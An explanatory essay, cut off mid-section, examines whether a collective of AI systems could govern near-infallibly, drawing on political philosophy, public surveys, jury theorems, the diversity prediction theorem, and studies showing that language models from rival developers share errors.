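# Could a collective of advanced AI systems be a near-infallible authority for governance?

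## What would a near-infallible AI authority be?

A near-infallible AI authority is a hypothetical group of advanced AI systems whose joint verdicts on public questions would be wrong so rarely that checking them would seem pointless. It would make decisions that bind a whole population, such as laws, budgets and emergency measures. Political philosophers use the term epistocracy for rule by those who are more likely to decide correctly, and AI epistocracy is the version in which AI systems rule. Whether such an authority could exist depends partly on mathematics and on how AI systems make mistakes. Even a very low error rate would not settle whether anyone should obey it.

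### Where the idea comes from

Plato gave the best-known early version in the *Republic*, in the fourth century BC. His Socrates argues that cities' troubles will not end until philosophers become kings or kings take up philosophy, because only philosophers know what is good and can govern by it. He compares a democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm and dismiss the one man aboard who can navigate. But Plato did not think his rulers were infallible. In Book VIII, they miscalculate when to breed the next generation of rulers, and the city's decline starts with that mistake.

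In his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and could calculate everything that followed. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Laplace thought human minds would always be infinitely far from this. The later study of chaos gives reason to think machines would be too, because tiny errors of measurement can grow until a forecast is useless. A government that was almost never wrong would need to know much of what ought to be done, as Plato's kings do, and much of what will happen, as Laplace's intelligence does.

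The modern versions replace philosophers with engineers and then with software. In Hedges's interview *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, the historian Jill Lepore, a critic of automated government, connects Silicon Valley's interest in it with the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century.

Atreides (2023) argues in *The Human Governance Problem* that governments now need machine judgement. His reason is that people and teams have a more or less fixed "cognitive bandwidth", roughly the amount of information they can take in and reason about, while laws and economies keep getting more complicated. Past a certain point, he says, people stop reasoning a problem through and fall back on mental shortcuts, of which he counts around 200. As examples of complexity, he cites the US tariff schedule, which was 4,334 pages long in 2022, and bills in Congress that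 approach or exceed 1,000 pages. He thinks even a moderately sized city is already too complex for people to manage well.

One of his examples is the Colorado River. In a 1922 compact, states in the American south-west allotted themselves 15 million acre-feet of water a year from a river that carries significantly less. This was a serious failure, but bandwidth is an odd explanation for it, because comparing the allotment with the river's flow is easy. Poor early data or hard bargaining between states would explain it at least as well, and a cleverer adviser would not obviously prevent hard bargaining.

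Atreides wants artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can expand its own capacity to fit the problem. He reserves the term for systems with consciousness and free will as well as human-level ability, a much stronger requirement than most AI researchers set. Many such systems, each starting from a different human philosophy or local culture, would advise governments, which would still make the decisions. He says the systems could share knowledge without loss and that a bad actor could not realistically deceive the group. He offers no test of this last claim, and his own laboratory was preparing systems of the kind he recommends, though he grants that AGI is no "magic bullet". His evidence is about the weakness of human judgement and doesn't establish how good the replacement would be.

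Other writers consider giving AI more than an advisory role. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander treats the state as a service provider. He argues that cities would let robots collect rubbish if they did it better than people, and he sees no reason to exempt legislators. He imagines an election between four human politicians and an AI candidate that is smarter than all of them, cannot lie, has no selfish aims and consults wiser people where it is weak. He also sketches a legislature of AI representatives, one per citizen, each of which would vote as its citizen would with more knowledge and time, and could be overruled. The election example has some force, but Alexander assumes that the candidate is competent and honest, which real voters would have to find out for themselves.

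Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, uses a similar hypothetical, the "algocrat", an AI that has read everything in digital form and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good, regardless of what voters prefer. He presents it as a challenge to political philosophy. He argues that anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to regard handing power to such a system as a moral obligation once it had overcome its biases and its vulnerability to hacking and manipulation. Eagleman (2026) discussed the question for a general audience in a podcast episode, *Will It Someday Make Sense to Elect an AI President?*

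### What the public says

In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in eleven countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm with access to respondents' data in order to "maximise your interests". The Center for the Governance of Change's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) reports that 51% of Europeans were in favour, the figure that comes up most often in this debate. Support was 66% in Spain, 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in the United Kingdom. Over 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 were in favour, while most of those above 55 were against.

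That result is weaker than it looks. The sample, according to NBC Washington, was 2,769 people, or about 250 per country. The question was about giving an algorithm only some of the seats in a parliament, and its wording assumed that the algorithm would serve the respondent. When the same survey asked about single decisions, only about a third of Europeans preferred an AI to a civil servant for deciding on their welfare payments or visa, even after being told that AI is often more accurate than humans. People who would accept an algorithm in parliament but not for their visa application may mostly be expressing a low opinion of parliament. Two years earlier, IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reported 25% support for AI making important decisions about running the country, but the two questions differ too much to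 show that support doubled.

Newer surveys distinguish trust in AI from willingness to obey it. In the 2025 results reported in the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 58% of respondents trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives do. But in the ninth round of the project's Global Dialogues, which asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community's decisions handled, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them and 8.4% chose a human deciding for them, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. 65.8% said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than humans.

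These participants came from an online panel, and 67% of them were under 35, so the percentages do not describe any national public. But younger people were more favourable in IE's survey, which makes the refusal harder to attribute to the sample. In the United States, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, also from an online panel. Fewer than one in ten would give an unsupervised AI the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a university place, parole or earlier medical treatment, but 34% would let AI assist with hiring.

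### All-knowing, unable to err, or rarely wrong

An infallible source cannot be wrong, but it need not be omniscient, which would mean knowing every truth. A source that spoke only when it had a proof might never be wrong and still know very little. Reliability, a weaker property, is the rate at which a source correctly answers some class of questions, and near-infallibility is reliability so high that people see no point in checking. *ASI as the New God* (Uyar, 2024) gives the example of a one-dollar calculator, whose five-digit multiplications nobody checks by hand.

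Uyar compares the features of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that outperforms the best human minds in almost every field, with those of a god. Gods are supposed to know all events and thoughts, including future ones. An ASI would make forecasts from a vast and growing store of data, from the open internet to the sensors in household appliances. Uyar calls this "constructed omniscience". He says it stays within the limits of human knowledge and technology, but he expects the ASI's insights and predictions to "approach the infallible".

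Access to records does not guarantee accuracy, because records contain errors, much of what a government needs to know is never recorded, and even a complete archive of the past does not by itself yield a correct forecast. Uyar concedes part of this, saying that no one is infallible and that people would see the system as omniscient whether or not it was. More usefully, he describes a loop in which success leads people to believe the system is infallible, that belief brings it more power, and officials find it comfortable to leave the hard decisions to it. The system would not have to be nearly infallible for this to happen. A long run of good results would be enough, and a system that was wrong one time in fifty could produce one.

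Testing a claim of near-infallibility requires deciding in advance which questions it covers, what counts as an error and how many errors are too many. The choice of questions can make a system look more reliable than it is. A machine that answered "no" every time someone asked whether a particular bridge would collapse this year would almost always be right, but its answers would be useless. A system could also be right on 999 of 1,000 routine tax cases and still be poor at deciding when to declare a state of emergency.

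Giving advice is also different from having binding power. An epistemic authority is a source you have reason to believe because it is better placed than you to reach the truth in some domain, as a doctor is for most patients. You can weigh the doctor's opinion together with your own reasons, or you can let it replace them, which philosophers call preemption. Either way, the doctor has no right to operate without your consent. Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions for others, which is distinct from skill at making them. In practice, advice can work much like an order if officials never dare to reject it.

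Finally, the claim is usually about a collective, which here means several AI systems and a procedure (voting, averaging or discussion) that turns their judgements into one verdict. How much a collective helps depends on the kind of error its members make. Suppose five systems estimate the cost of a railway. If their errors are random, some too high and some too low, the average will tend to be closer to the truth than a typical single estimate. But if all five learned from records that leave out cost overruns, their estimates will all be too low, and so will the average. Averaging doesn't remove this systematic error because it goes in the same direction each time. When systems tend to go wrong on the same questions, their errors are correlated, and a second opinion is less useful than it appears.

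### The claim in five steps

With these distinctions in place, the case for deferring to an AI collective breaks down into five claims.

1. **Governance questions have correct answers.** If there is no fact about whether a city should put its spare money into nurseries or hospices, only a conflict between things people value, then the most capable system has nothing to find.
2. **AI systems can find those answers.** A question can have a true answer that is out of reach. There is a fact about how depositors will react to a rumour next spring, and it may be impossible for anyone to know it now.
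3. **Combining the systems removes the errors that remain.** Each system might be excellent and the group no better than any one of them, because all of them miss the same cases.
4. **People can verify the result.** A collective might really be right 99.9% of the time while nobody outside it could tell that from 97%, for instance because the consequences of its decisions take decades to appear.
5. **Such reliability justifies deference, or even rule.** Someone can grant everything above and still deny that being right confers a right to command. Most participants in the Global Dialogue took roughly this position when they accepted that AI was more accurate and refused to let it make the rules.

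The conclusion needs all five claims, and each can fail even if the ones before it hold. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33% ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The 80% is only for illustration, but claims that are individually plausible can easily be improbable together. More modest conclusions need less support. For example, consulting an AI collective is justified if its advice improves on what officials would otherwise have.

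### One error in a thousand

Suppose all five claims hold, and each of the authority's decisions has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The chance that it gets 1,000 decisions right is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one error and about a 26% chance of two or more. The error rate would have to drop to about 1 in 100,000 to bring the chance of any error in 1,000 decisions below 1%.

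A government that makes thousands of decisions is likely to get at least one wrong, so it matters which one it is and whether anyone can undo it. If the authority sets the wrong opening hours for public libraries, a council can fix them next month. Uyar imagines an ASI that has already eradicated several diseases and that proposes, in a terrible pandemic, to sacrifice a small part of the population to save millions. If that decision is the mistake, it can't be undone, and nobody will have stopped it because the other 999 decisions were good.

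The assumption of independence matters just as much. A second authority might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a hidden flaw that makes all 1,000 of its decisions wrong, and otherwise make no mistakes. Its expected number of errors is one, so its average error rate is the same as the first authority's, but its chance of making any error is only 0.1%, against 63% for the first. Which of them an AI collective would resemble depends on whether its members make mistakes for separate reasons or for the same one.

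## Why might many AI systems together be more reliable than one?

If AI systems make mistakes for separate reasons, a group of them can be far more reliable than any of its members. Suppose nine systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on fewer than one question in a thousand.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

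In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about groups that vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every judge has the same probability $p$ of choosing correctly, that $p$ is greater than one half, and that the judges' errors are independent, so learning that one judge was wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. Under these assumptions, the probability that a majority of an odd number of judges is right increases as the group grows, and approaches 1.

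For $n$ judges, the probability of a correct majority is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The formula adds up the chances of every possible correct majority. With three judges and $p = 0.6$, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 judges the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles near 60%, which is a majority.

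The same process makes a group of poor judges less reliable than any one of them. If $p = 0.45$, the share of correct votes settles near 45%, so a majority of 101 judges is right only about 16% of the time, compared with 45% for a single judge.

When members differ in ability, a majority vote can also be less reliable than the best member alone. Suppose two AI systems that are right 60% of the time join one that is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right only about 79% of the time. Giving the strongest system more votes would avoid this loss, but only if people knew which system was strongest on the question at hand.

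Governments also choose among more than two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a similar theorem holds when the option with the most votes wins. Each judge only has to be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. For example, if each judge has a 31% chance of picking the best of four budgets and a 23% chance of picking each of the others, a large enough group will almost always choose the best one.

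Read literally, these theorems imply that any large enough group is infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this "untenable" and defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable. The problem is the theorems' assumption that judgments are independent. Judges who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake because they rely on the same witness, statistics or method.

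Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on the 90% of questions where the evidence is sound, and 30% of the time on the 10% where it is misleading. Each judge is then right 66% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, a majority of 101 such judges would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But because they all rely on the same evidence, the majority would get nearly all the misleading questions wrong and be right only about 90% of the time, even with a million judges.

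Adding judges improves reliability more if each one brings new evidence. Ten doctors who each run their own test on a patient together know more than ten doctors who read the same test result, although something unusual about the patient could still skew every test. AI systems that all judge a proposed law from the same records would be like the doctors who read the same result. They might interpret the records differently, but more systems would not provide new evidence.

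### Averaging estimates

Many public questions ask for a quantity, such as the cost of a railway or next year's unemployment rate, and there the natural method is to average. If the true value is $\theta$, the individual estimates are $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and their average is $\bar{x}$, then

$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

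The squared error of a group's average estimate equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. This is the diversity prediction theorem, which the American social scientist Scott Page helped to popularise. It is an algebraic identity that holds for any set of numbers, so unlike Condorcet's theorem, it needs no assumption about independence or competence.

Suppose a railway will cost £10 billion, and three systems estimate £6 billion, £12 billion and £15 billion. Their squared errors are 16, 4 and 25, which average 15. The mean estimate is £11 billion, and the variance of the estimates around it is 14. The squared error of the mean estimate is therefore 15 − 14 = 1. The mean is off by £1 billion, which is half the error of the best single estimate.

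If all three systems had learned from records that leave out cost overruns, they might have estimated £6 billion, £7 billion and £8 billion. Their average squared error would be about 9.67 and their variance only about 0.67, so averaging their estimates would reduce the squared error only slightly, to 9.

More disagreement can make a group less accurate, because making estimates more varied usually changes their individual accuracy too. If the £15 billion estimate in the first example were £24 billion, the variance would rise from 14 to 56, but the average individual squared error would rise from 15 to 72, so the group's squared error would rise from 1 to 16. The theorem does guarantee that the group's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors, which is a good reason to average when nobody knows which member is best.

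### Diverse problem-solvers against the best ones

Besides voting on or averaging finished answers, a group can work on a problem in turns, with each member improving on the previous member's solution. Hong and Page (2004) reported in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a randomly chosen team could beat a team of the best individuals at this kind of task.

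Hong and Page's problem-solvers, or agents, searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged around a circle. Each agent was an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, such as 12, 4 and 13. That agent looks 12 positions ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 4, then 13, then 12 again, and stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value. There are 6,840 possible agents. In a team, when one agent got stuck, another continued from the same position, until none could find an improvement. Ten agents picked at random did better as a team than the ten that did best alone.

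Page explained in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* that the best problem-solvers may not make an effective group if they tend to think alike. Diversity here meant differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it, which need not match differences of race, gender or age.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson reproduced the simulation, and the agents she lists show the mechanism. Her ten best agents had only ten different step lengths among them. Three of them used the same lengths (6, 10 and 17) in different orders, so they would get stuck in the same places. A sample random team had 19 of the 20 possible lengths, which gave it nearly twice as many ways to escape from a position as the best team had.

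Thompson nevertheless thought the work was badly flawed. Hong and Page had also published a theorem, which Page later described as true in the way that 1 + 1 = 2 is true. Thompson found a counterexample in which two positions had the same value. Ruling out such ties repairs the theorem, but she argued that it then does little more than restate its assumptions. These imply that any agent working alone sometimes fails, that all the agents working together always succeed, and that extra copies of an agent add nothing.

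Thompson illustrates this with six agents, one for each face of a die. If we roll the die 50 times, the resulting team will almost certainly include all six agents, so it will find the highest value. If we instead roll it 10,000 times and keep the 50 best agents, they will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best agent, which sometimes fails. No employer can hire 50 copies of one applicant, so Thompson concludes that the theorem has no bearing on hiring. This part of her objection is weaker for software, because a company can run 50 copies of its best model. If the copies behave identically, the company gains nothing from the other 49.

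Thompson also denied that diversity explained the simulation. Hong and Page had scored the diversity of two agents by counting the places where their lists differed. She built teams with the highest possible diversity score, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She credited randomness instead, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms. But under Hong and Page's score, the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are completely different, even though agents with those lists get stuck at the same positions. Her experiment is therefore strong evidence against that measure of diversity, but much weaker evidence against the idea that a team benefits from having more ways to escape when one agent gets stuck.

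Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that her criticisms were "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity and that she did not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics, though he found value in her discussion of randomness. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson offers a more modest defence, that the model shows it isn't a conceptual truth that the best individuals make the best team. A coach choosing a relay team should pick the fastest runners, but for some other tasks, picking the best individuals produces a worse team.

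Later work gives little support for a stronger claim. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models provide no reliable evidence of when. In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues found that the result depends on how random the values around the circle are. When neighbouring positions have similar values, as similar solutions to real problems often do, teams of the best performers can do better than diverse teams. One of Page's own conditions for the result is that all the problem-solvers must be smart.

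The model has a more serious limitation for government because it assumes that every agent can see the value of the position it has reached and that all agents agree on that value. The team therefore always knows whether a change is an improvement, but officials who revise a pension law have no such measure.

### Building AI as a group

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) apply this research to AI. They complain that developers compete to build the single best model and that benchmarks reward them for it. They expect deep scientific breakthroughs to come from teams of AI systems that think differently from one another, because such teams would search more widely, pursue unpopular ideas for longer, and let some members take risks while others stay cautious.

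An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of stomach ulcers, and most researchers blamed excess acid. A few kept working on the bacterial explanation, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published decisive evidence for it. A more uniform research community might have dropped the idea altogether.

Singer and Garzino Demo describe three sources of diversity. The simplest is chance. Language models choose words partly at random, so several runs of one model can explore different answers, especially if users increase the randomness. Another is perspective, which users can vary by telling one copy to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. The deepest is constitution, meaning differences in training data or underlying design. For instance, a system that combines a neural network with formal logic is less likely to share the errors of an ordinary language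 model.

Some proponents of a collective do not think it is enough to ask one model to play devil's advocate or criticise its own work, because the critic has the same training as the model that gave the answer. If that training left a gap, say about how two chemicals interact, the critic will generally share it. They also reject "mixture of experts" models, which send different inputs to different parts of one network, because developers train those parts together towards a single objective.

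This warning is in some tension with their acceptance of role prompts as a source of diversity. The two are compatible if prompts change what a model focuses on but not what it has learned. An "economist" and a "political theorist" made from the same model might raise different, useful objections to a rent-control bill. But if the model had learned a wrong figure for the number of empty homes in the city, both would probably use it.

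The paper makes an argument but reports no experiments with AI teams. It also overstates the support from Hong and Page's theorem, even though Singer had co-written the study that tied their simulation result to random landscapes. The paper is about discovery, where one success among many failed attempts can be enough because other researchers can test it. A government, by contrast, usually enacts one policy and may never learn how the alternatives would have turned out.

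Some companies already build such teams. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe a data-analysis product with more than 50 specialised agents, in which critics can veto the work of planners and executors. They recommend using models from several providers. They report that the system catches over 90% of internal errors before users see them, and that the checking adds 38.6% overhead.

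The logic is sound if the critics have different blind spots. Three critics that each miss 10% of errors independently will together let through one error in a thousand, but if they all miss the same 10%, they will let through one in ten. The interception figure comes from the product's own vendor and is weak evidence of how well critics would catch errors in laws or budgets. Vetoes also suit data analysis better than government, because a bad chart can wait for another draft, while blocking an emergency measure has consequences of its own.

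### What the case needs

A collective has to be competent on the particular question it faces. A system that is right on 90% of all questions might be right on only 40% of questions about bank runs, because it has few past cases to learn from. If the other systems have the same weakness, Condorcet's theorem works in reverse, and a larger collective will give worse advice about bank runs than a smaller one.

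The members' errors also have to be independent. Suppose the nine systems from the start of this section all get 2% of questions wrong because they rely on the same misleading source, while their other errors are independent. Each system can still score 90% overall, so their individual test results would look the same as before. But the majority would now be wrong about 2% of the time, more than 20 times as often as with fully independent errors, and adding a thousand more systems that rely on the same source would not bring the rate below 2%.

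## Do AI systems make the same mistakes, and does discussion correct them?

AI systems often make the same mistakes, even when competing companies built them. A vote among several systems is usually more accurate than a typical system in the group but often less accurate than the best one. Discussion tends to produce agreement more than accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, forecasts and rough numerical estimates. Many of the models studied date from 2024 or earlier, but tests that include newer models show similar results.

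### What a correlated opinion is worth

Suppose $n$ systems estimate the same quantity. Each has errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and no overall tendency to guess high or low. The errors of any two have correlation $r$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the group's average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

The average of $m$ independent estimates would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth, its effective number:

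$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If $r$ is above zero, the effective number approaches $1/r$ as the group grows and never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | 3 systems | 15 systems | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies. Three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding a thousand more like them would not raise that figure above 1.3. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of people. At a correlation of 0.2, fifteen people are worth about four independent forecasters, roughly three times as many as fifteen of the models.

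The formula is about averages, but votes have a similar limit. The theorists Franz Dietrich and Christian List pointed out that judges who share misleading evidence will be wrong together, no matter how many judges there are.

### How often systems share a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. In a vote, this makes it harder for the right answer to win, because the wrong votes are less split. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by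 chance.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions themselves. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so two students who had never met would also choose the same wrong answer on more than a third of the questions they both got wrong. But if most of the systems choose the same wrong option, it wins the vote regardless of why they agree.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often when they were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer had no such link that Kim and colleagues knew of, yet they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A government that consulted both would in effect be getting advice from a single source.

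More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for developer and model design. This is probably because better models make fewer careless mistakes, which differ from model to model. Their remaining errors are on questions where a wrong answer seems especially plausible, or where the sources that all developers use are misleading. Developers may also be converging on similar methods. A group of strong models can still be more accurate than a group of weak ones, but working as a group improves its accuracy less.

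Shared errors also make AI systems worse at checking one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, that model overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but when one model wrongly rejects someone, the others are more likely to do the same than if their errors were independent.

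Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen older and newer models, from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 down to much weaker systems such as Cohere's Command R. They answered 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini, the best single model, was right on 90.5%.

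Majority voting improved accuracy, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it doesn't help is too strong. The fifteen models' scores average 74.6%. The vote scored almost ten points higher, and only four of the models beat it. But if fifteen systems with that average score made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time, so the vote achieved less than half of the improvement that Condorcet's theorem predicts.

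For 98.4% of the questions on Colombian law, at least one of the fifteen models had the right answer, but that would be useful only if someone could tell which one. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of nine models on 2,005 questions about cancer care, uses this kind of coverage to distinguish two problems. When adding models hardly increases the number of questions that at least one gets right, the models are redundant if they mostly agree and share a blind spot if they often disagree. By that test, the blind spot in Colombian law was small, because there were only five questions that no model answered correctly. Of those, one depended on a document that the models did not have, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested doctrine.

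### When every system is wrong at once

If every system in a collective gives a wrong answer, neither voting nor choosing which system to trust can produce the right one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that, in a pool of 15 frontier models, all 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set (3.3%) and on 6 of 200 harder ones (3.0%). The study is the most current of these tests because its wider pool of 67 models includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

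These joint failures were far more common than the average correlation between pairs of models would predict, even when the pool had only one model from each company. Suppose, for example, that 15 systems are each wrong on 10% of questions, including 3% on which they all fail together, and that their other errors are independent. The correlation between any two systems' errors is then only about 0.28, so by the formula the group is worth about three independent systems. Three independent systems would all be wrong on 0.1% of questions, but these 15 are all wrong on 3%.

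Credit analysts faced the same problem with bundles of loans, where the average correlation between borrowers can badly understate the chance that very many default together. A collective of AI systems is near-infallible only if such joint failures are rare, which a low average correlation between the systems' errors does not establish.

The 3% figure is uncertain because it rests on a few questions. For the harder set, the statistical range is 1.1% to 6.4%. Faulty answer keys would inflate the figure, because if all fifteen systems answered a question correctly but the key was wrong, they would all be marked wrong. But even if half of the joint failures were of this kind, all fifteen systems would still be wrong on about 15 questions in a thousand.

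### Shared errors in forecasts

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now older models, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025, so some outcomes might have been in the models' training data. But the correlation was still 0.78 after Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three models answered correctly and with extreme confidence.

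The correlation overstates how much the models share a bias. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Two forecasters who correctly gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have identical errors and a correlation of 1, though neither had made a mistake. The figure of 0.77 therefore reflects both shared misjudgement and the unpredictability of the events. The comparison with people is also inexact, because the range of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from earlier research, not from people forecasting these 568 questions.

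Two other results suggest that some of the error was real misjudgement. All three models leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The Metaculus crowd also had a much better Brier score than any of the models. This score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so perfect forecasts score 0 and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The crowd scored 0.084 and the best model 0.161, though people could follow the news while a question was open.

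If people copy the models, human judgement could lose its independence too. To test for this, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd moved towards the forecasts the models would have produced, but it also moved towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, the models' remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero.

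This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. Spiro calculated that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. The forecasters also could not have consulted GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2023, because neither existed yet. People who forecast as a serious hobby are also probably harder to sway than officials who have a deadline and no strong view on the question.

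### Why the errors coincide

The most obvious cause is shared training data. Developers train their models on much of the same public internet, so the models can all pick up errors that are common there. Spiro found that the Metaculus crowd's errors before ChatGPT closely matched the models' errors across five subject areas (correlation 0.87). He suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training text. Five data points are too few to establish this, but it would explain why systems from rival companies err in the same direction.

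Shared methods may also contribute. The leading models use the same basic architecture, the transformer, and companies refine them similarly, by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Spiro lists both as possible causes but does not separate their effects from those of shared data.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. The answers came from 15 small and medium-sized models that anyone can download. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with its answers skewed towards about a million. After the researchers removed that trend, different models' average errors on the same question still had a correlation of 0.60 to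 0.69.

Models from the same family were not clearly more alike in their errors than models from different families, which suggests that the cause is not specific to one company. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not tell whether the cause was similar training text or something about the questions. Removing the 5.5% of questions suspected of having wrong answers in the key changed the shared error only slightly, so those answers were not the main cause.

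A third cause may grow over time. AI systems write more and more of the text on the internet, and developers train new systems on it. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, simulated this on a small scale. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, pooled the text the copies generated, retrained them on it, and repeated the process ten times. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

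The single model did best at first because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, four models did best on average. Sixteen models started out much worse because each had so little data, but they improved over the rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text slowed the decline, but diversity had a larger effect.

The models in these experiments had at most about 355 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of today's leading systems, and predicting Wikipedia text is not the same as judging policy. But diversity made each model worse in the first round and helped only later, so a developer that cares about its next release would have an incentive to choose the single model.

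### Does deliberate diversity help?

Singer and Garzino Demo, the philosophers who want AI built as a group, named chance, perspective and constitution as sources of diversity. Researchers have now tested versions of all three.

Combining answers from several copies of a model helps when their errors are random slips. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, on arithmetic problems. One copy was right 81% of the time, and a majority of five copies was right 99% of the time. On Fermi questions, however, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that most of the error was the same in every copy. The correlation between two answers from one model was about 0.91, so thirty copies were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. A team of thirty typically reduced a single copy's error by 1.7%, whereas independent answers with no shared bias would have reduced it by 74% to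 79%.

Increasing the randomness of the models' answers made them differ more than four times as much but changed the team's error by about 1% at most. Running a model many times may also miss good alternatives. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked frontier models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers and got only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know about 200. This is harmless for a theorem, but a cabinet that asked ten times for ways to reduce traffic might get the same standard proposal each time and conclude there was no other.

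*Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (Patel, 2026) tested whether copies of one model reason differently when given different roles. Three copies worked on 100 school maths problems, one as a methodical solver, one as a sceptical verifier and one as a concise expert. Patel converted each copy's reasoning into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how much the lists overlapped. By this measure, the three copies supplied about 2.2 independent lines of reasoning.

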